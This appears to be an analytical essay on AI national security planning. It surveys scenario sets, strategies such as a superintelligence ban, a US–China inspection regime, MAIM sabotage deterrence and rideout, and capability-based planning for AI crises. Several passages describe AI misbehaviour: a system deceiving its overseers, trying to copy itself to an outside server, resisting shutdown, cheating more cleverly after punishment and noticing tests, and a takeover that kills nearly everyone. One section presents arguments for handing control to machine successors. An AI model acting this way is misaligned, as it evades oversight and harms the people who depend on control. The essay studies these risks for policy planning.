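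*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five futures, three of which assume superintelligence. In the first of these three, two or more rivals control it and the danger is war. In the second, a single power controls it and the danger is global tyranny. In the third, nobody controls it and the danger is human extinction. A planner who treats superintelligence as a single scenario would miss that a remedy for one of these dangers could worsen another. For example, giving a single government control might end the race between rivals but create the conditions for tyranny.

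| Exercise | Futures in which machines stop short of surpassing people | Futures in which machines surpass people |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress stalls, slows or continues | Progress accelerates (machines match or surpass people), with superintelligence as a variant |
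| CFG | Plateau, Big AI | The set extends to an intelligence explosion |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI Stall, Precarious Precipice | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) |

The share of alarming scenarios in a set does not show how likely an alarming future is, because the scenarios were chosen for other reasons. The Canadian organisers chose theirs to bring out neglected security risks, while the British office wanted a set that any department could use. A minister may nonetheless read one alarming scenario out of five as a 20% chance, and three as 60%.

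### The single storyline

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors took the opposite approach in *AI 2027*, a detailed month-by-month story. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its research, and has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. A small committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using a system that may be deceiving them. In one ending they race on, and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and keep control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

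A storyline like this makes its assumptions easy to find and shows who makes each decision. But every added detail makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true as a whole. If a plot had ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Some of the authors expected these events later than 2027.

A scenario with dates can be checked against events. In early 2026 the AI 2027 team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It judged that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. The pace may change, however, and the team had an interest in the result because it was grading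 its own work.

Even so, grading short-range predictions addresses a gap that Sarma and colleagues identified in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting. Surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models give central dates for AGI that are still in the future, so nobody can yet check which method deserves more trust. Short-range predictions can be checked sooner. But success in predicting next year's test scores is weak evidence that a forecast is right about the most important step in *AI 2027*, from machines that write code well to machines that improve themselves explosively.

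### Running a retraining scheme through three futures

Suppose the UK government offers a year's training to office workers who lose their jobs to AI, with most places on courses in supervising AI systems. The Government Office for Science's scenarios contain enough detail about work to test this policy.

The scheme does well in Augmented Growth. Integrating and overseeing AI creates many jobs, wages rise and unemployment stays level. But many workers depend so heavily on AI that they struggle when it fails, so the courses should also teach people to do the work without it.

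In Transformation Economy, firms have almost stopped hiring beginners but still want experienced experts, and a one-year course cannot supply ten years of experience. Only half of the displaced workers find jobs. If there were 100,000 displaced workers and 50,000 vacancies, training everyone at £10,000 each would cost £1 billion and still leave half of them out of work. If the shortage is of vacancies rather than skills, the scheme mostly changes who gets the jobs. Which shortage it is is unclear from the narrative, so the department would need to find out. Income tax receipts are also falling as welfare costs rise, so the scheme runs short of money just as demand for it peaks.

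Most new job openings in that future require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Courses in care or construction would therefore get more people into work, usually at lower pay. Those jobs might not last a whole career, because the office thinks large-scale automation of physical work is increasingly likely by 2040.

In the Take-Off scenario, the economy booms, but the gains go mainly to people who own assets, and most people can no longer contribute much through mental work. Training thousands of AI supervisors would be harmful as well as wasteful. They would approve the decisions of a system that deceives them, and because they were certified, everyone else would wrongly believe that humans were in control.

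A department acting on these results would keep the supervision courses small at first, shift training places towards in-person work, and fund the scheme from something other than taxes on wages. It would also prepare income support that doesn't depend on finding a job. The Government Office for Science listed AI skills as a "low regret" area in its earlier set of scenarios, reasoning that every scenario looks better if more people can use AI safely and effectively. That holds for a modest programme, but not for one that serves as the government's main response to displacement.

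The choice of scenarios also affects what such a test can show. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) builds its scenarios from two variables, AI progress and workforce readiness. Employers may find these scenarios useful, but a government testing a retraining scheme should be careful with them, because the scheme is supposed to change workforce readiness. In a scenario that starts with a well-prepared workforce, something like the scheme has already worked.

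### Where scenario sets fail

People who receive a range of futures tend to plan for the middle. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected the level of AI in 2030 to match one of the two middle trajectories, although all of them thought a much wider range was plausible. The middle scenario in the British set is Augmented Growth, which has a boom, secure systems and steady employment. The narratives are supposed to exclude British policy, but in this one the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on international safety standards. A department that uses it as its central case therefore assumes that another part of government has already done the difficult work of reaching that agreement.

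Removing the pleasant scenario would not be much better, because a set of only disasters gives officials nothing to aim for. They could instead work through Take-Off first, while they have the most time and attention, and require the plan to include some action for it.

The 2030 horizon causes a different problem. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the upheaval starts in 2029 and the narratives stop about a year later, which leaves little time for gradual disempowerment to appear. The office covers the following decade in a short outlook at the end of each scenario, which includes the automation of physical work, the possible need for a new social contract and the most extreme threats from misaligned systems. Many experts also expect AGI well after 2030, so scenarios that end there may lead officials to think that an uneventful 2030 means the danger has passed.

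Planners can partly fix this by joining scenarios, since the office accepts that the world could move from one into another. They might run Slow Burn until 2032 and then start Take-Off in 2035. The delay would give institutions more time, but in Slow Burn investors also cut back on safety research. Governments could therefore face a late take-off with better laws but fewer people who know how to inspect AI systems.

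The most serious omission is that the narratives rarely say who must do what. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The scenario doesn't specify who in London should receive such a memo, who would contact Washington, or whether anyone could order a British data centre to disconnect. The office left these details out on purpose so that departments could supply their own policies. But each department tests its own plan, so a decision that no department is responsible for can go untested.

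CFG names more of the actors. After the attacks in its Plateau scenario, NATO turns a cyber defence centre into a round-the-clock coordination hub, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency emergency powers. This detail makes the scenario easier to picture, but no government has agreed to the response it describes.

A planning team can keep the British narratives and add a decision sheet to each. For the leaked memo, the sheet would list the official who decides, the law that authorizes them, the information they would have that day, and the hour by which they must act. Capability-based planning goes further by sampling crisis scenarios systematically, so that the list of decisions does not depend on which five stories the experts voted for.

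## Choosing what the plan should achieve

Suppose the memo leaked in Take-Off reaches the right official in London, and she has the legal power to disconnect a data centre. She still needs to know what the plan should achieve. If the government wants to stop machines from surpassing people at all, she should disconnect the system and press Washington to do the same. If it mainly wants to avoid a war, she may first have to make sure that nobody abroad mistakes the shutdown for an attack. Between March 2025 and July 2026, researchers and campaigners published four detailed aims of this kind. An older school of thought holds that people should let machines succeed them.

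### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd have listed five hard national security problems that AGI would create, and any aim can be tested against them. Speaking to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave these definitions:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
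2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a country powerful, for example by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Countries that adopt the technology well could gain more than the country that invents it.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act as an independent player in the world, pursue goals its makers never intended, and resist being turned off.
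5. Instability: the race to build AGI might start a war, even if the technology never works, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do.

The five problems on the list concern national security, particularly American security. The list leaves out livelihoods and political leverage except where they affect a country's power, so a government could solve all five problems without preventing gradual disempowerment. The list is still useful because advocates of each aim tend to concentrate on one or two of the problems.

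### Preventing superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best humans. He objects to the combination, so he would accept a system that designs drugs better than any chemist but can do nothing else, or a broad assistant that acts only under supervision. He calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to transform medicine and speed up science.

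He would enforce his limits through computing power, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run models. Governments would cap both amounts, by law and through security features built into the chips. The cap on running a model would limit how fast it can operate. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, which makes them pay for any harm even if they were careful, while makers of more limited systems would be exempt.

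In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The signatories ranged from Susan Rice, a former US National Security Advisor, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in *Persuasion* in June 2026. Under his proposal, the US would ban superintelligence at home, bring other countries into an agreement, and respond to attempts to build it elsewhere with export controls, sanctions and intelligence work. Miotti thinks governments could catch violators because almost all of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on machines from one Dutch company, and the data centres are large enough to track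 by satellite.

The cap on computing power works only while superintelligence takes a great deal of hardware to build, and Miotti concedes that better algorithms and chips might change that within a few years. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, governments would have to lower the cap by a factor of about 1,000 over ten years (2¹⁰) to keep the same systems out of reach. By then, the cap might cover computers that universities and ordinary firms use.

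Critics also say that if one country stops, its rivals will carry on. Mitre told RAND that a moratorium addresses the risk of a rogue machine but could let China or another country race ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. Aguirre replies that nobody can win such a race. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he gives four ways it can end: the racers stop, one of them gets AGI and disables the rest, they destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He argues that a government that saw a rival about to win would attack first, and that if several arrived together, they would have hurried too much to keep control of what they had built. This is a good argument against expecting a clean victory, but it doesn't show that the racers will agree to stop, because each may prefer a dangerous race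 to a pause that it suspects another will break.

Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear nonproliferation, which also once looked hopeless, and notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and several more countries built their own. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to go without it too, and Miotti himself says a single violation could be fatal.

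### Reaching it under an agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *Plan A* in July 2026. *Plan A* describes, year by year up to 2040, what would happen if the US made only good choices while other countries behaved as they normally would, including cheating when that benefits them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project who speaks only for himself, explains how the central agreement between the US and China would work.

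The two governments first take joint control of new chips by ordering the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They then trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too big to hide, and use sales records to look for the rest. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install and check equipment that shows what the other side is doing. Engineers would need one or two years to prepare that equipment. Each government can then see almost everything the other trains, so neither has to trust the other.

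Kokotajlo's team wants AI to advance at a moderate pace under this regime and gives three reasons for not going too slowly. The first is that agreements collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that technology improves until a laboratory-sized computer can train a dangerous system, after which nobody can verify compliance. The third is that someone might be cheating with the missing 1.5% of chips, and the team calculates that they would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

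That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a training run would take 100 days on all of a country's chips. On 1.5% of them, it would take about 18 years (100 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 6,670 days). But if better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, a violator could wait 3.7 years, start then, and finish 1.4 years later, about five years after the agreement. The signatories would therefore have to slow the spread of research as well as control the chips.

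It is harder to explain why both sides would sign. The team thinks China would, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States has a reason to refuse, because it would give up its lead. In the story, American leaders change their minds after several "Mythos moments", shocks like the one in April 2026 when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at cyber attacks. They conclude that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the AI they are racing to build. That reply is coherent, but *Plan A* assumes its American leaders are wise, so it shows that a good outcome is conceivable without showing how likely it is. A country such as Britain would also have to live under rules written by two other governments.

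### Competing under the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to keep competing and want to stop any of them from making a reckless bid for dominance. They borrow from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

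States have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Data centres are also easy to damage. A state trying to stop the project would start by spying and move on to covert sabotage, for instance through an insider who tampers with a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Each government knows that the others have these options, so it should hold back from such a project.

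To keep sabotage from growing into a general war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance. The strategy's two other parts are for governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a moratorium triggered by certain AI capabilities, because armies want those capabilities. They also reject a secret American crash programme, since China would notice it and respond.

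Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, sees no clear threshold for carrying it out, and thinks it could make a crisis worse. The missing threshold is the most serious of these objections. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but identifying a bid for superintelligence means guessing what somebody else's training run will produce. Suppose that a strike would be sure to work, but would start a war a tenth as bad for the government as being dominated. The government should then strike once it puts the chance of being dominated above 10%. Two analysts reading the same intelligence might put that chance at 5% and 20%, and only the second would advise a strike.

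A defender of MAIM can answer that the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, gives this some support. It models the race as a series of moves by the US and China, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, a pattern that neither side can improve on by changing course alone. But an equilibrium may still be bad for everyone, as arms races are. The model also assumes two calculating players, which leaves out frightened officials and third countries.

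### Getting through without a war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the sabotage proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) then proposed an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the US to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and offer no plan to win the race or slow it down.

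Their word "rideout" comes from nuclear history. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons, so in a crisis each had a reason to fire first. By the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive an attack, so leaders could wait, and crises became less intense. For AI, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the systems that support AI harder to disrupt, and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. In an interview with RAND (2026), Mueller compared the race to shooting rapids, where surviving is a large part of the task and nobody controls the current.

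The strategy needs a transition slow enough for people to adapt. Frelinger expects a long and uneven one, with AI advancing at different speeds in different fields. Aguirre's four endings omit that possibility, and it is the real disagreement between the two camps. If one laboratory could go from a good research assistant to superintelligence in a few months, there would be little time to harden anything. Rideout also offers little against a machine that escapes control, and Mueller acknowledges that the geopolitical focus leaves out other concerns.

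Supporters can reply that the government has only limited influence over the pace of AI, so it should work on what it can change. They can also deny that caution means losing. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success by net benefit, the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that recovers quickly from accidents might do better than one with better models. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) extends the idea beyond defence, to the economy, individuals and communities. It is the only RAND proposal discussed here that addresses much of what people could lose besides control.

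### Accepting machines as successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He expected them to replace biological people and carry human culture forward. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training machines through reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for the handover to AI rather than resist it. Both men want intelligence to continue and grow, whether or not it stays human.

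Succession has a simple mechanism, in which people keep building more capable machines and gradually hand things over to them. The conditions a successor should meet are harder to state. In *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, Faggella introduces his podcast by asking how people should define and create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy. A machine that outdid people at everything might still feel nothing, and a world of only such machines would have nobody to enjoy what they achieved.

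The other main difficulty with succession is consent. Aguirre describes superhuman AI as a replacement species, and most people have never agreed to be replaced. Supporters can say that every generation gives way to its children without being asked, but parents usually choose to have children, and children don't usually push them out early. No elected government could adopt succession as an aim and expect to be re-elected. Planners should still know about it, because someone who holds that aim may be designing the systems they have to regulate.

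The aim also has a milder form. Aguirre himself allows that humanity might one day choose to build machines that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. On that view, later generations may decide whether to allow succession, and the task now is to stop a few companies from deciding for them.

### What remains if prevention fails

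If somebody builds a superintelligent machine in spite of a ban, the government needs another plan. The historian Michael Bess gave this question a chapter called "Plan B for strong AI", although he thinks people should refrain from building such machines until they can show them to be stable and obedient. Bess (2018), in *Wisdom at the Brink*, breaks it into six nested questions:

1. Is a superintelligent machine possible?
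2. If so, will people build one?
3. If they do, will the takeoff be hard (sudden and self-accelerating) or soft?
4. If it is soft, will one power come to dominate the world?
5. If one does, will it be malevolent or benevolent?
6. If none does, how will people live with the machines?

Bess thinks people would probably be powerless against the machine after a hard takeoff, and that nobody can know beforehand what it would do. So no fallback plan exists for a hard takeoff, and anything useful has to be done before one. A soft takeoff becomes more likely if governments and companies prioritize safety over power and flexibility while they still can. Spending on safety would be worthwhile even if the ban held.

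A soft takeoff still leaves the problem of who owns the machines. Bess recalls that the US alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly urged it to use them in a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Truman's government declined, which Bess attributes to the character and culture of American leaders. That is a poor safeguard to rely on again, so a serious fallback would try to prevent any single party from controlling advanced machines.

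Bess's question applies to the other aims too. *Plan A* needs a procedure for when an inspector finds an unlicensed data centre. Under MAIM, a government has to know what it would do if its sabotage failed.

### The five aims against the five problems

RAND has not scored these aims against its list. The entries below are inferences from how each one is supposed to work.

| Aim | Wonder weapons | Systemic shifts | Empowered nonexperts | Artificial entities | Instability |
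|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent superintelligence | Helps if every leading power complies | Slows them, but Tool AI still changes armies | Partial, since existing models remain | Its main strength | Eases the race, but enforcement could cause clashes |
| Agreed regime (*Plan A*) | Helps while inspections work | Leaves two powers ahead of everyone else | Helps, because governments know where the chips are | Buys time for safety research | Helps until the agreement breaks down |
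| Threat of sabotage (MAIM) | Stops the project before it pays off | Tries to profit from them | Helps, through controls on chips and models | Indirect, by deterring reckless projects | May worsen it through a mistaken strike |
| Rideout | Makes a first strike less decisive | Helps armies adapt | Limits the damage but not the access | Offers little | Its main strength |
| Succession | Offers nothing | Accepts them | Offers nothing | Welcomes them | Offers nothing while governments still compete |

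*Plan A* has the best row in the table, but it also requires the most from governments. An aim with modest effects that a country can pursue alone may be worth more than a better one that depends on China's agreement. Rideout and the threat of sabotage are the two aims the US could start on alone.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, records his warning that progress on one problem can unintentionally make another worse. In his example, a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, might secure an American lead and so protect the country from someone else's wonder weapon, but it might also frighten China into racing, which would add to instability.

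Attempts to share the technology create similar problems. Bess describes how OpenAI's founders feared that a single owner of AGI would dominate the world, so they set out to build it first and spread it widely. They admitted that the competition might leave too little time for safety. Sharing AI widely also gives more nonexperts capable guidance, so trying to prevent one country's dominance can both reduce the time for safety and increase the risk of misuse.

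The aims can undermine each other in the same way. A threat of sabotage works only if data centres stay vulnerable, but Rideout would make them harder to disrupt. If the US protected its AI industry so well that no rival could stop a training run, China would lose the deterrent that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on, and might feel pressed to strike before the protections were complete. *Plan A* would gather chips at a few known sites for auditors to inspect, but those sites would be convenient targets if the agreement collapsed. A government that adopts a little of each strategy could end up with data centres that are too well protected for threats of sabotage to work and too secret for auditors to inspect.

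Taking the steps in the right order can reduce these conflicts. Two governments could agree on inspections of their data centres first, then harden the sites once each can see that the other's are doing permitted work. If they hardened the sites first, inspectors might never get in.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

These camps disagree in large part about facts, most importantly whether people can control machines far more capable than themselves. Aguirre calls such systems inherently uncontrollable, and Miotti sees no technical solution coming. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is less absolute. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He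 says nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, and thinks the world should probably slow down now.

Christiano also reports that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This makes reassuring test results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test of unauthorised targets might mean that the model was better behaved, or only better at noticing the test. Researchers could get closer to an answer by learning to inspect a model's reasoning directly, and a planner who is unsure about control has good reason to fund that work.

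Whether rivals would comply is also a factual question, though nobody can test it in advance. One slightly encouraging precedent, cited in RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), is the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. But both governments probably wanted that rule anyway, so the agreement is little evidence of whether either would give up something it badly wants.

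A third dispute concerns how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants weighed possible American responses to AGI. Those who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage took more seriously the options that would speed up American AI but reduce stability. In a mathematical model by RAND, the choice between speeding up and holding back depends on the same belief, weighed against the perceived risks. Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a new military technology well has mattered more than inventing it. If that holds for AGI, coming second is bearable and the case for racing is much weaker.

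### Disagreements that evidence could not settle

People who agree on all these facts can still choose different aims. Suppose losing control to machines counts as a loss of 1, and domination by a rival state as a loss of *v*. An all-out race carries a 10% risk of losing control and, to favour racing, we assume no risk of domination. An agreement cuts the risk of losing control to 2% but leaves a 30% chance that the rival cheats and dominates. The expected loss is 0.10 from racing and 0.02 + 0.3*v* from the agreement, so the agreement is better only if *v* is below about 0.27. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as losing control should therefore choose to race, while someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should choose the agreement.

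If the risk from racing is 50%, Christiano's coin flip, and the risk under the agreement is 10%, the agreement is better for any *v* below about 1.3, which includes everyone who considers domination no worse than losing control. When the risk from racing is high enough, people with quite different values should make the same choice, so the argument about control deserves much of a planner's attention. The 30% chance of cheating is invented, and a government would want its own estimate.

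Evidence would not settle other disagreements. Proof that machines were conscious and kind might persuade Sutton's critics that a handover would be good for the universe, but a person may still want humans to keep running their own affairs. People also disagree about who is entitled to decide. *Plan A* lets two governments set the pace. Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make any irreversible choice, but he has not found a way for it to do so.

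In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for things the rival camps could build together, including a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for other work to continue. Aguirre and Kokotajlo could both support data centre inspections for that purpose. They would disagree once the inspections had worked for ten years and the machines were ready, because *Plan A* depends on using the agreement before it decays, while Aguirre would hold the machines back until people had decided to allow them.

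## Working out what a government must be able to do

Data centre inspections appeal to rival camps because they serve several different aims. A government could look for other abilities that do the same before it decides which aim is right. Planners call such an ability a state capability, meaning something a government can do to a given target, such as ordering a data centre to stop a workload. It is easy to list dozens of capabilities, soon more than a government can fund, and choosing among them is difficult when nobody agrees on what is coming.

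### Deciding without a forecast

Most official planning, including the use of risk registers, follows a "predict-then-act" approach, in which analysts estimate the future and then recommend the best action for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this approach works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, people either argue about the projections instead of the options, or choose a plan that fails because the future turns out differently.

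Preparing for the most likely threat can be a poor choice even when the forecast is right. Suppose a ministry expects one of eight AI crises, and gives the most likely a 30% chance and each of the others 10%. A plan that works only for the most likely crisis has a 30% chance of being useful. A more general measure that does nothing in that crisis but helps in five of the others has a 50% chance. The specific plan may still be better if it helps much more when its crisis comes. But under deep uncertainty the ministry doesn't have these percentages, so it cannot make the comparison.

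Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails. First, the people responsible agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. Finally, everyone compares ways of fixing the weakness and, if necessary, repeats the process. They want a robust plan, one that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they expect.

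A water agency in southern California used the method to check its 2005 plan, which ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Of the six uncertain factors, three in combination led to the high costs: rainfall fell by 10% or more, noticeably less of the rain reached the aquifers, and the climate affected imported water more than expected. Without having to decide whether this would happen, the agency added more recycling and storage and agreed to review the plan every five years, which cut the number of expensive futures to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the result.

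The other case they describe shows how much can depend on one hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office thought the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, and found the guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

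Both cases relied on a computer model that could calculate costs from a set of assumptions. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis, in which the outcome may depend on how an unfamiliar system reacts to being shut down. Planners can borrow RDM's sequence of steps, but they have to replace the computer runs with human judgment, which is slower and harder to check.

### Planning for abilities instead of threats

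Defence planners had a similar problem after the Cold War, when they no longer had one obvious enemy to prepare for. In 2002 the RAND analyst Paul Davis set out a method of capability-based planning for the Pentagon in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. Capability-based planning means acquiring abilities that suit a wide range of challenges, under uncertainty and within a budget. Without a budget, planners could ask for everything that any scenario might require.

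Davis starts with a varied list of possible conflicts and asks which difficult missions recur in them. One is to halt an invading army quickly. He sets a measurable goal, stopping the army within 100 km, and breaks the mission into parts: getting forces there, setting up command and communications, dealing with air defences, and attacking the army. An army can advance 40 to 100 km a day against weak opposition, so the defenders have 1 to 2.5 days. When Davis varies the army's speed and size and the strength of the defence, only certain combinations of abilities meet the goal. Having many aircraft helps little if air defences keep them away for five days.

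Davis chooses between options using a scorecard that compares their effectiveness with their cost. In his illustration, a standing joint headquarters scores higher than an extra fighter squadron and costs less than half as much. He made up the figures, but he thought the headquarters would rank well even if many of the assumptions changed.

Planners who start from abilities can still take threats into account. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) criticises the earlier style of planning more for relying on single scenarios than for using threats. Using more scenarios can still mislead planners if the scenarios are too alike. The US government derived its Target Capabilities List, an inventory of what emergency services should be able to do, from 15 national planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the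 list towards terrorist attacks. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

Britain has a similar exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, officials assessed 23 response capabilities this year and for the first time set up a team to challenge the findings. They test the capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so they could test the response to an AI crisis if they had suitable scenarios.

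RDM and capability-based planning fit together easily, because capability-based planning is used to decide what a plan should contain and RDM is used to test it. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the Pentagon's choice of munitions.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Planners need a way to find candidate capabilities before they can rank them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. Someone develops a system, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Governments can act on the first two steps by restricting which systems exist and who can get them. The paper is about the other three, where society adapts to systems already in circulation.

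Adaptation comes in three kinds. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less common, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its files. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and by giving very few people access to sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

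The three kinds work in sequence, so modest measures can have a large combined effect. If avoidance cuts 1,000 attempted attacks to 500, defence stops 90% of those, and remedy prevents lasting damage in half of the remaining 50, the company suffers lasting damage from 25 attacks instead of 1,000. The calculation assumes that every attempt would otherwise have done lasting damage, and that an attack which gets past one layer is no more likely than others to get past the next. The second assumption would probably not hold for a very capable attacker.

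Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important because AI gets harder to restrict as it gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses of AI. A country such as Britain has another reason to focus on adaptation, since it has little say over what American and Chinese companies develop but can do most of its adapting alone.

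The scheme also covers a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. The harmful use is widespread reliance on AI for general decisions. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and humans cannot effectively oversee them. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in certain roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, as medicines must pass trials. They could defend against it by requiring human approval and rigorous audits, and remedy it by removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, as competition authorities break up companies.

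That last remedy is doubtful, because by that stage the authority may depend on AI for its own work and may no longer have the power to remove an AI decision-maker. Bernardi and his co-authors accept that some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early. A planner preparing for loss of control should therefore put most of the effort into avoidance and defence, and count a remedy only if somebody has shown that it would still work after control had weakened.

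### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

In their August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues combine these ideas into a method for AI crises. They begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power through AI, AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class they choose three questions, called axes, each with two possible answers.

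| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not been improving itself |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | Few or many hold the AI |
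| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many hold the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves |

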